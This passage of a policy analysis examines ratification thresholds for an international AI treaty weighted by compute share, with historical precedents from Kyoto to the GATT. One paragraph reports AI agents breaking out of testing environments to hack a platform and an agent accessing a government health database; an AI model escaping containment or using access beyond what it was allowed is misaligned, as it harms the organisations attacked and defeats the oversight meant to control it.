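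A stricter ratification rule at home can have a similar effect. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that divide a fixed gain and must each approve the deal internally. A group gets a larger share if it requires a larger majority of its own members, whatever the group's size. By this reasoning, the two-thirds vote that treaties need in the US Senate should strengthen American negotiators. But the gain in the model is fixed, whereas the Senate might reject every version that the other states could accept.

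McLean and Stone note that, in bargaining theory, constraints negotiators know about should not cause a breakdown, because negotiators can adjust the terms to them. Constraints that are hidden, or that emerge only after signature, are more likely to prevent ratification. In the Kyoto negotiations, even a known constraint caused trouble, because the Europeans took the US Senate's public opposition for a tactic. A government that often cites domestic difficulty as a tactic risks being disbelieved when the difficulty is real.

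Committing to a tough position can also go wrong when several states do it at once. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models a negotiation in which each player can announce a minimum share below which it will reject any deal. Some commitments then fail by chance, as when new evidence gives a government an excuse to back down. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of players grows. If agreement from all but one is enough, the delay disappears, because a player who demands too much can be left out.

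For a treaty, then, the number of veto holders matters a great deal. Two or more veto holders effectively bargain under a unanimity rule, and none risks exclusion by demanding too much. Miettinen and Vanberg mention a possible case from NATO, where new members need unanimous approval. Before Finland and Sweden applied in 2022, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, publicly objected. Observers interpreted this as an attempt to extract concessions. Miettinen and Vanberg also quote Putnam's warning that rallying voters behind a tough position can harden their attitudes, "hampering subsequent ratification of a compromise agreement".

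### Why drafters make states pivotal at all

Drafters accept the risk of hold-out because a minimum participation rule can solve the problem of free riding. Each state would like the benefits of a treaty without its burdens, so it is tempted to let the others ratify if the treaty can enter into force without it.

*Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz 2006) models this with states that each emit either one unit of pollution or none. Every unit does 1 unit of harm to each state, including the emitter. Suppose there are ten states and emitting is worth 4 to the emitter. Without a treaty, all ten emit, because each gains 4 and bears only 1 of the harm it causes. Each ends up with 4 − 10 = −6. If none emitted, each would have 0.

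If the treaty needs all ten ratifications, a state that refuses blocks it and gets −6, so it does better to ratify. If the treaty needs only nine and the other nine have ratified, the tenth gets 4 − 1 = 3 by staying out and continuing to emit, compared with 0 by joining. Requiring all ten prevents this free-riding because the treaty can't take effect without every state.

Such a rule lets one unwilling state stop everybody. Kohnz assumes that governments know their own benefit from emitting but not each other's. In the ten-state example, a state that gained more than 10 from emitting would not ratify under any quota, so it could block the treaty if the quota were 100 percent. When such states may exist, Kohnz finds that the best quota is the lowest one that still gives the other states a reason to join. If states ratify one after another, early decisions reveal information that can lead some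 otherwise willing states to hold back, and the expected total gain is lower than if all states decide at once.

Earlier work was more optimistic about finding a generally suitable threshold. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a Good Atmosphere*, found that the best ratification level for a climate treaty is fairly robust to changes in circumstances. Kohnz points out, however, that in their simulations the best level does depend on how the benefits are distributed among states. This could matter for AI, where states' stakes in a treaty may be as uneven as their compute.

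States may agree to such rules even if they do not plan to join. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model a game in which states first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. Only some states join, and the treaty holds because they just meet the minimum. A state that intends to stay out can still favour the minimum, presumably because it stops the members from leaving the work to each other. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes these rules as also addressing uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. With a minimum in place, a government can ratify early without fear of being bound almost alone.

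A treaty can wait a long time for the ratifications it needs. *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) gives the example of Kyoto's second round of targets, which covered 2013 to 2020 and needed 144 ratifications. It reached that number in October 2020 and entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period.

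A survey of delegates to the climate negotiations suggests that not every state wants to be pivotal. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, found that delegates from small countries favoured a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries preferred a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted emission thresholds low enough for a treaty to enter into force without their countries. A state that planned to sell its ratification would want a threshold that could not be met without it. Perhaps these delegates expected pressure to join rather than offers of payment.

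Research on free riding mostly examines states of similar weight, and Kohnz explicitly leaves out side payments. In the ten-state example, every state is pivotal and has the same claim on the others, so it is unclear who would pay whom. Under a compute threshold, the United States has a far stronger claim than the rest. The threshold makes the treaty impossible without the United States, which stops it from free-riding but also allows it to ask for payment.

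### What each holder of compute could charge

With a threshold of 50, 67 or 80 percent of compute, the United States is like the single pivotal state in the example, and no other holder can undercut its price. The others' offers are limited by how much they value the treaty, and they would have to agree on who pays. All of them would benefit from American ratification no matter who paid for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. In dealing with Russia, the European Union could avoid some of this difficulty by negotiating as a bloc.

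If the United States wants the treaty more than anyone else does, it may have to pay other states to ratify instead of being paid itself. With a threshold of 50 or 67 percent, it can bring the treaty into force without paying anyone, but at 80 percent it needs partners. Suppose ratifying would leave each small holder 5 worse off. The three needed to replace China would want 15 in total, so China could charge no more than about 15 for ratifying. If the small holders would gain from the treaty, China could charge nothing.

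China would recover its position if four of the small holders refused, because the United States and the remaining two have only 78 percent and the treaty would need China. Small holders could benefit in the same way. If China and three of them had refused, each of the other three could ask the rest for 22.5 on the example's figures. These high prices would depend on the other states continuing to refuse, and could end if one of them changed its mind.

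A state may also be able to charge a price because others want it bound by the treaty, even if they don't need it to reach the threshold. A treaty that limits American AI development but not China's might be worth little to the United States, even if three small holders could bring it into force. The United States could then make its own ratification depend on China's. Small holders can replace China's 10 percent in the entry clause, but not its promise to restrain its own developers. China could therefore charge a substantial price with a power index of zero, because the indices measure influence over entry into force and not the value of what the treaty does afterward.

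### How export controls change the bargaining

The United States can also affect how both sides would fare without a treaty. Its export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and the equipment and components used to make them, which slows the growth of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch attributes this partly to American controls, which limit the main ways Huawei could expand.

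In the hold-out model, the better off a state would be without a treaty, the more it can charge for joining one. Suppose the controls make the United States 10 better off without a treaty, so that its gain from joining falls from 10 to 0. The payment then rises from 45 to 50. If the controls also make the other states 20 worse off without a treaty, the treaty's value to them rises from 100 to 120, and the payment becomes (120 − 0) ÷ 2 = 60. This further increase occurs only if the treaty would give those states some relief from the controls. A treaty that left the controls in place and froze each country's compute at its current level could be worth less to China than no treaty.

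Export controls also affect which states can meet the threshold, if the parties keep the table of shares up to date. They slow the growth of other states' compute, which helps the United States keep a share large enough for a veto. The United States can also choose which partners' shares grow. If it allowed enough chip sales to raise one ally's share from 3 to 8 percent while keeping its own at 72, together they could meet an 80 percent threshold. China and the other small holders could then demand little in return for ratifying. Russia had no comparable way to change its position under the Kyoto Protocol, because the protocol fixed emissions shares at their 1990 levels.

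This leverage is limited, partly because chips get past the controls. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. The American lead also depends on building data centres quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build, but in their model a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. They call the lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. If American officials came to share that view, they might see more value in a treaty that slowed everyone and ask for less in return for ratifying it.

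### What the United States might ask for

The concessions below are inferences from the hold-out model and from Russia's conduct over Kyoto. They do not describe any government's stated position.

A pivotal state is most likely to ask for generous limits. Russia's most valuable concession was an emissions ceiling based on a year when its emissions were high. The United States could seek compute limits based on its capacity at a favourable date, with exemptions for data centres already under construction. It might also want military computing excluded. These concessions cost the other governments no money, but they weaken the treaty. If they go far enough, the treaty is no longer worth 100 to the willing states.

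The United States could also ask the parties to accept its export controls as compatible with the treaty, or to adopt similar ones. Either would improve its position whether or not the treaty lasted. It might insist on inspections in China before its own limits took effect, although China would probably demand the reverse. It could also seek electricity and sites for American data centres from its allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, so such an offer would be valuable.

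China would most obviously ask for relief from the chip controls, especially those on memory. The small holders might want guaranteed access to chips. The United States would be the main state able to grant either request, by issuing export licences. It could later revoke those licences, so a careful government would want the promise written into the treaty or the chips delivered before it ratified. Russia joined the World Trade Organization almost eight years after ratifying Kyoto, which is a reason to want the benefit before ratifying. The willing states would prefer to provide it afterwards, because a state that already has what it asked for has less reason to ratify.

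The need for domestic approval could limit all of these exchanges. Köke and Lange (2017), in *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints*, find that uncertainty about ratification can sometimes increase the gains from a stable agreement, partly because it gives more countries a reason to join the negotiations. But in the American case, the Senate's refusal alone would stop the treaty. Foreign governments might make major concessions to a president and still see the treaty fall short of a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so they would have good reason to make those concessions conditional on the vote.

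## Is a United States veto a fault in the rule or the reason for it?

Whether the American veto is a fault depends on what the treaty requires. A cap on AI training would achieve little while the United States, with 72 percent of the world's compute, stayed outside it, so for a cap the veto is the reason to have the rule. Incident reports and shared safety tests help whichever states adopt them, so a rule that makes them wait for the US Senate is at fault. This matters in practice because American officials said several times in 2026 that they oppose global governance of AI.

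### The case for waiting

Without the United States, a limit on AI development would cover at most 28 percent of the world's compute and would not restrict the most advanced work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by every country except the United States would delay the most advanced AI by even less, because the United States would continue developing it.

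The covered share would also shrink quickly. If the other states froze their compute while American capacity kept growing at the world's recent pace of 3.3-fold a year, the United States alone would have as much compute in a little over three months as the whole world has today. After a year, the states under the limit would hold about 11 percent of the total.

Some restricted work would move abroad. A developer that could not run a large training job in France or Japan could rent American chips over the internet. Scher and colleagues foresee research being split across borders this way, and their draft makes each state responsible for the part that happens in its own jurisdiction. This covers all of the work only if every state involved is a party to the treaty.

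The early ratifiers would meanwhile be held back by the limit and get little safety in return. An entry threshold prevents this, since their obligations begin only once the United States has accepted the same ones.

This assurance covers little beyond the start of the treaty. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, and the AI proposals do the same. Scher and colleagues set the notice period at 12 months. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest builder so far took to complete a frontier data centre. If the United States left, the treaty would normally continue among the remaining parties. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end only because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, and there is little reason to think a court would treat a fall below a required share of compute differently.

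The argument for an American veto also supports a Chinese one, at least for a treaty that halts frontier development. Scher and colleagues think a halt must cover all countries, and that even a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Yet at current shares of compute, an 80 percent threshold lets the treaty enter into force without China. The threshold ensures that other states are not bound without the United States, but it doesn't give the United States the same assurance about China, which is probably the one senators would ask about first.

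### The case against waiting

If all 100 US senators vote, 34 of them can stop a treaty that every other government in the world has ratified. Even if they later changed their minds, the delay could do lasting damage. The Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force until Russia ratified it, sixteen months after Switzerland did. At the current pace, world compute would grow almost fivefold in that time.

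Scher and colleagues argue that a late limit is harder to enforce than an early one because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities. Better algorithms also cut the operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters.

A veto also affects the treaty's text before anyone ratifies it. Negotiators who know that the treaty cannot enter into force without the United States will write what they think the Senate might accept, and a president may later ask for further concessions. They may weaken the treaty and still not get the ratification. At Kyoto, American negotiators obtained emissions trading despite European doubts, and the United States then did not ratify the protocol.

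While they wait, the other states forgo measures that would work without American ratification. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes two incidents that show how much such measures could do. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Under a treaty the United States had not joined, Australia could warn other governments about an intrusion like this. It would have more trouble finding out why the agent accessed the database, because the developer and most of its records are in the United States.

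Inspection would lose more, because inspectors could enter American-owned data centres in member states but not the much larger ones in the United States. Common safety tests would lose less, since a member state can require any company selling there to pass them, wherever the company trains its models.

The figure of 28 percent may also understate what the other states could do about the supply of chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of the Scher draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses. Compute is therefore a poor measure of whose participation matters to a treaty that tracks new chips. Such a treaty would badly need the Netherlands, which has very little compute, and Taiwan, which most states do not recognise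 and which could not easily ratify.

### Which obligations need the United States?

A simple comparison separates the cases. Let V be what the treaty is worth to the other states if the United States joins, and u what it is worth to them if the United States stays out, both after costs. Let p be the chance that the United States ratifies when the treaty cannot start without it, and r the chance when it can. With a veto, the other states can expect pV. Without one, they can expect rV + (1 − r)u. The veto is better for them when

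(p − r)V > (1 − r)u.

For a cap on training, u, the treaty's value without the United States, is probably negative, because members give up work that continues there. The veto is then the better rule unless it makes American ratification less likely. For incident reporting, u is positive, so the veto is worth having only if it makes American ratification more likely. If V, the treaty's value with the United States, is 100 and the veto raises the chance of ratification from 20 to 30 percent, the veto is worth having only if u is less than 12.5.

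It is uncertain whether a veto raises that chance at all. It does in Kohnz's model of free riding, because a state with a veto can't stay out and still benefit from the treaty. But a veto gives no such incentive to a government that dislikes the treaty itself and would rather see it blocked. A treaty already in force without the United States might even attract it to join, if American companies wanted one set of rules for their foreign markets. The comparison also leaves out the loss from delay, which counts against the veto whenever u is positive.

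| Obligation | Value to the others without the United States | Does an American veto suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or halt on large training runs | Probably negative | Yes, and so does a Chinese one |
| Inspection of data centres | Some, for sites in member states | Mainly where inspection enforces a cap |
| Tracking of chip production | Some, if the Netherlands and Taiwan take part | Partly, but compute is the wrong weight |
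| Incident reporting | Considerable, though American records would be missing | No |
| Common tests and standards | Considerable, through access to members' markets | No |

A treaty containing all five would have to apply one entry rule to obligations that need different ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts everything in one text for illustration, with the expectation that governments will divide it among several treaties. It cites the nuclear precedent, in which states set up the inspection agency, banned the spread of weapons and cut arsenals through separate agreements over 35 years.

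### The UN Charter: five named states

Under Article 110, the United Nations Charter entered into force once China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had ratified it, along with a majority of the other signatories. Because the article named these five states, each of them could veto the Charter's entry into force.

The drafters had a recent example of a treaty that took effect without the United States. The Treaty of Versailles, which contained the founding text of the League of Nations, needed ratification only by Germany and three of the five main Allied powers. It entered into force in January 1920, while the US Senate was still debating it. That March, senators voted 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The League then had to run collective security without the world's largest economy.

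The League's failure to keep the peace had many causes, and American membership might not have prevented it. Its record still fits the distinction between kinds of obligation. The American absence weakened its security guarantees, but its bodies for public health and refugees still did a good deal of useful work. If Versailles had given the United States a veto, those bodies would not have existed in that form.

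Under the Charter's rule, all five powers were members from the first day, and the Charter still took effect less than four months after it was signed. States signed it on 26 June 1945, the US Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2 in July, and the Soviet Union was the last of the five to complete ratification, on 24 October.

The Charter's terms also gave the five powers a veto over Security Council decisions and amendments to the Charter. Smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference. Tom Connally, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, warned them that if they defeated the veto they would have no Charter, and ripped up a draft to make the point. They gave way, and the veto has since blocked the Council from acting on many of the conflicts it was meant to deal with.

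### The test-ban treaty: forty-four named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It enters into force only after 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. The annex lists the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes but had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to being listed and announced that it would not sign. The other governments kept the clause and adopted the treaty at the UN General Assembly without India's support.

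Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999 by 51 to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was mirroring the American position. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty cannot enter into force until all nine of these states do too.

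The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its signatories have built a network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests. Those were the only confirmed nuclear explosions in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Until the treaty enters into force, however, its ban is not legally binding and the signatories have no right to inspect a suspicious site.

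The number of named states explains part of the difference between the two treaties. If each state independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, there would be a 90 percent chance that all five ratified, but only a 41 percent chance that all 44 did. A long list is also worse because real refusals are not independent. As long as India refuses, no other state on the list is pivotal, so a supporter in the US Senate cannot argue that an American vote would bring the ban into force.

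At current shares of compute, a threshold of 50, 67 or 80 percent gives only one state a veto, so it avoids the problem of a long list of required states. But the test ban treaty also failed because its drafters required ratification by a state that had already refused to join. None of the five powers named in the UN Charter had refused to join, and four of them (all but France) had worked out most of its terms in talks the year before the conference.

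### What the published AI drafts say

None of the published AI treaty drafts examined here weights ratifications by compute. They use compute to define what states must restrict, but contain little or nothing about which states must ratify before the restrictions begin.

Of these proposals, only *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has a numerical entry rule. It would prohibit AI systems whose development takes more than 10²⁴ operations, and would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Any two states, such as Luxembourg and Malta, could start the treaty, and no state could block it. This rule allows the treaty to start quickly, but it gives a government no assurance that anyone who trains large models will be bound.

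None of the Scher draft's fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force, although one schedules a review conference three years afterwards. The draft on the book's website also lacks a condition. It gives states 120 days from entry into force to gather their larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, but doesn't specify what brings the treaty into force. Unless governments added a condition during negotiations, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and the treaty would enter into force only when all the negotiating states had consented to it. That is unremarkable for a treaty between two countries, but if 190 countries negotiated one, every government would have a veto, including those of small states such as Luxembourg.

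The drafts are much clearer on participation. MIRI describes the Scher draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later. The two would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so either could block an amendment or a short-notice inspection, even of a site on its own territory. This veto would be more lasting than any that an entry clause could give. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as reflecting geopolitical realities, and argue that the agreement will be more flexible if few parties have to approve changes. The website's draft instead has a council of fifteen, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and lets a majority approve inspections.

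The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, proposes a treaty under which national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. It considers the participation of the United States and China necessary for the treaty to be effective. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign. In a scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war over American AI development. The resulting agreement applies mostly to the United States.

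Several drafts rely on pressure to bring in reluctant states. The website's draft creates a presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties, and Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions. These tools would work on most countries but would work poorly on the United States, where Nvidia is based.

### Where the United States stands

The Trump administration had rejected the idea of a global AI framework before the UN meetings of autumn 2026. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a summit in Washington that governments should approach AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In the same debate, President Trump dismissed international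 control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

The next day the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for international safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that concern about control was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

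At home the administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Such an accord needs no Senate vote and creates no obligation to other countries, so it would not count toward a treaty threshold.

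In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the United States and China did not sign. The text includes shared alerts about serious incidents but no deadlines or common risk limits, so it is weak evidence of what a binding treaty could do without the American government. It does show that some incident reporting can begin before the United States joins.

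Guterres repeated the call for a framework on 23 November in Barbados, this time asking states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The United States does not seem to have replied publicly by early December, but Trump had already rejected the idea in September. The American position resembles India's in 1996. If governments now drafted a treaty with a threshold of 50 percent or more, its entry into force would depend on a state that had refused in advance.

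A later president could take a different view but would still need the Senate's consent for a treaty in the constitutional sense. Some agreements can bypass the Senate. Barack Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement in 2016 on presidential authority alone, and an AI treaty could count such an acceptance toward its threshold. But Donald Trump has since withdrawn the United States from the Paris agreement twice. Other governments would be relying on a commitment that might last no longer than one presidency. A binding cap on American companies would probably need legislation from Congress in any case.

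The administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. MIRI's suggested path to a halt makes secure channels between the two countries an early step, well before any limits on training. The September agreement contains no such limits. If the two countries negotiated them in a bilateral treaty, each would have a veto simply because the treaty would need both parties, and together they would account for 82 percent of the world's compute.

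## Which rules weaken the veto, and what does each give up?

Every rule that ends the American veto lowers the share of compute that the treaty is guaranteed to cover when it starts. A threshold of 50 or 67 percent guarantees at least 72 percent of the world's compute, whereas a treaty that can start without the United States can start with 28 percent or less. The rules differ in how far below 28 percent the coverage could fall and in which state can block the treaty next. A poorly chosen rule can give the veto to China, or give one to every other holder of compute.

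We can test each rule twice on the eight-holder example, first assuming the United States is willing to ratify and then assuming it refuses. The second case is closer to the American position at the end of 2026.

### Lowering the threshold to 25 percent

At a threshold of 25 percent, a state needs more than 75 percent of compute for a veto, so the United States, with 72 percent, would not have one. It could, however, bring the treaty into force alone, so drafters would also want to require a minimum number of ratifying states.

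If the United States refuses, the other seven states have 28 percent between them, 3 points more than the treaty needs. China's 10 percent is larger than that margin, so China becomes pivotal, as Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol. Each small holder has only 3 percent, so any one of them can stay out without stopping the treaty, but a second small holder's refusal would stop it.

Raising the threshold from 25 to 26 percent, or requiring "more than" 25 percent, would make each of the seven pivotal if the United States refused to join. Lowering it to 18 percent or less would make none of them pivotal, because the six small holders could bring the treaty into force without China, and China could do so with three of them. But the treaty might then cover only 18 percent of the world's compute.

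A low threshold also stops preventing an American veto if the American share of compute grows too large. If that share rose above 75 percent, the United States would regain its veto over a 25 percent threshold, because all other states together would hold less than 25 percent. On the current trend, this could happen soon if shares are regularly updated.

### Capping the largest weight

A treaty could cap each state's weight at 25 points. This would lower the American weight from 72 to 25 and the total from 100 to 53. If entry into force required half of the new total, or 26.5 points, and the United States joined, it would need only one partner with at least 1.5 points. That partner could be a small holder of compute instead of China.

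If the United States refuses, the other seven states have 28 points, 1.5 more than the treaty needs. Even a small holder has 3 points, so all seven are pivotal and any one can stop the treaty. The cap formally ends the American veto, but the treaty can enter into force without the United States only if everyone else joins. The American power to prevent action hardly changes. The United States is decisive in 126 of the 128 winning coalitions, a score of 0.98, compared with 0.90 under the 25 percent threshold and 1 with a full veto.

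A lower cap works better. If the cap is c points, for any c from 10 to 28, and the treaty requires half the capped total, then

slack after an American refusal = (28 − c) ÷ 2.

At a cap of 22, the slack is 3 and the small holders are no longer pivotal. China remains pivotal until the cap falls to 9, which also reduces China's own weight. At a cap of 3, every holder has equal weight, so the rule becomes a head count of four.

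Lowering the cap defeats the purpose of weighting states by compute. With a cap of 9, the United States and China count the same despite a sevenfold difference in compute, and the six small holders can bring the treaty into force without either.

### Leaving American compute out of the total

Kyoto's threshold counted only the emissions of industrialised states. A compute treaty could likewise exclude the United States' 72 percent share of compute and require 67 percent of the remaining 28 percent, which is 18.76 percent of all compute.

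This gives China a veto, because it has 36 percent of the remaining compute and the six small holders together have only 64 percent. The treaty would need China and any three of the small holders. American ratification would no longer affect entry into force. If China refused, the treaty could not start even if the United States and all six small holders ratified it, though together they would have 90 percent of the world's compute.

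Requiring 50 percent of the remainder removes China's veto. The threshold is then 14 points, which any five small holders can reach together, or China and two of them. If the United States refuses, no other state is pivotal. If China refuses too, the six small holders together exceed the threshold by 4 points, which is more than any one of them holds, so none of them can block entry into force alone.

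That result depends heavily on the estimate that China has 10 percent of world compute. In the other three published counts for the United States and China, China has between 54 and 60 percent of compute outside the United States. With that share, China could block the treaty at a threshold of 50 percent of that compute, and could also bring it into force alone. Under an ordinary 67 percent threshold, the same states hold a veto whichever estimate of China's compute is used.

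As a rough comparison, suppose the United States has refused and each of the other seven has an independent 90 percent chance of ratifying. The cap of 25 then gives the treaty a 48 percent chance of starting, and the 25 percent threshold gives it an 80 percent chance. The chance is 90 percent if the treaty needs 67 percent of non-American compute, and 99 percent if it needs half. The decisions would not be independent, however. China's would probably depend on the American one, especially for a limit on training, so these figures are probably too high for the rules that need China.

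### A second trigger after a deadline

A treaty can start with a high threshold and switch to a lower one if states have not met the first by a set date. In the eight-holder example, it might require 67 percent for two years and 18 percent after that. The United States could then bring the treaty into force at once by joining, or delay it for two years by refusing, but could not stop it. That is a long delay, because world compute would grow about elevenfold in two years at the current pace.

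The second trigger also changes the price that the United States could charge for ratifying. In the hold-out example, the treaty was worth 100 to the willing states (V) and 10 to the pivotal one (b), and the payment was 45. Let u be what the others would get from a treaty without the United States, and f what the United States would get from that treaty as an outsider. Ignoring the delay, equal division gives

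payment = ((V − u) − (b − f)) ÷ 2.

If u is 40 and f is 0, the payment falls to 25. But if the treaty caps training, and a cap without the United States would leave the others 20 worse off, the payment rises to 55 because they would now be paying to avoid that outcome. An automatic second trigger therefore suits incident reporting and common tests much better than a cap.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in February 2016, had a clause of this kind. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, all twelve had to complete their domestic procedures. If they had not done so within two years, six would be enough, provided they accounted for at least 85 percent of the group's combined gross domestic product in 2013.

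The drafters set the second trigger too high to help. The United States had about 60 percent of the group's output and Japan had more than 15 percent, so each held a veto under the fallback as well. Donald Trump withdrew the American signature in January 2017, and the agreement never entered into force. The other eleven countries had to negotiate a new one. They suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and replaced the output condition with a requirement for six ratifications. The new agreement took effect at the end of 2018. A fallback ends a veto only if the remaining states can reach its threshold, which for compute means a threshold of 28 percent or less.

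### Letting ratifiers start among themselves

The treaty can let the states that have ratified meet and decide whether to bring it into force, instead of relying on an automatic second trigger. They would know by then who had joined, so no state would find itself bound by a cap that its main competitor had refused.

To enter into force, the International Tropical Timber Agreement of 1994 had to meet separate weighted conditions for countries that produce timber and countries that import it. Governments did not satisfy these conditions in time. Those that had accepted the agreement met in 1996 and put it into force provisionally among themselves from January 1997.

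The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, let each state decide whether to wait for the others. By default, it would bind a state only after every country in the region had ratified and the nuclear powers had accepted its protocols, but a state could waive those conditions for itself when it ratified. Mexico and most of the others did so, and the ban bound them within a few years. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, both without a waiver, so the ban did not bind either of them until 1994.

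Under a clause like Tlatelolco's, if the United States refused to ratify, the six small holders of compute could still start the treaty at once, and China could ratify on the condition that the United States did too. No state could block any other. But the treaty would guarantee no minimum coverage, since two small holders with 6 percent of compute could start it. A conditional ratification can also last for decades, as when Brazil formally supported Tlatelolco's ban for 26 years before it had to comply.

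### Obligations that begin in stages

The entry clause can also set different thresholds for different obligations. Incident reporting and common tests might begin when states with 18 percent of compute have ratified, and a cap on training only when states with 67 percent have. Both can start together if the United States is willing. If it refuses, it can block only the cap, which needs its participation, and the other states can begin reporting and testing without accepting a one-sided cap.

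The IMF's founding agreement, written in 1944 and printed with its table of quotas in the U.S. Statutes at Large, set up the Fund in stages. Each member's weight was its quota, the sum it subscribed to the Fund. The agreement would enter into force when governments with 65 percent of the quotas had signed and accepted it. The Fund could begin currency transactions only after members with 65 percent of the quotas had also become eligible to buy currencies from it, which for most required agreeing on an exchange rate. The Fund came into being in December 1945 and began operations in March 1947. In the meantime, members could appoint governors and directors and settle exchange rates, and no country had to lend its currency to a fund that most others had yet to join.

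For AI, the second stage may never come. Governments that had a reporting system might feel less pressure to agree on limits, and the United States could cite the system as a reason not to accept the cap. The nuclear test ban treaty has been in a similar position for thirty years, with a working monitoring network but a ban that is not yet binding. Even so, staging gives up less than the other rules, because the states that start early take on only obligations that are useful to them even if the United States stays out.

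### Provisional application

Under the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A state can normally stop applying it by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. If the United States refused to ratify, the other seven could apply the treaty among themselves whatever the threshold. If the president supported the treaty but the Senate was slow to approve it, the United States might also apply the parts that existing American law allows.

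The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of rules for world trade after the Second World War, is the most successful example of provisional application. It could enter into force only when governments representing 85 percent of the signatories' foreign trade had accepted it, which never happened. Instead, a small group that included the United States began applying it provisionally in January 1948, without a US Senate vote, and the provisional arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

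The arrangement had weaknesses that would matter more for AI. Governments had to apply much of the agreement only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they could keep older laws that broke its rules. They could also leave on 60 days' notice, about half the shortest notice period in the AI proposals.

Provisional obligations can still be expensive. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators decided that provisional application had bound Russia anyway, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A government's lawyers might well therefore advise against applying an AI treaty provisionally while its parliament is undecided.

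### The IMF: from no veto to two long delays

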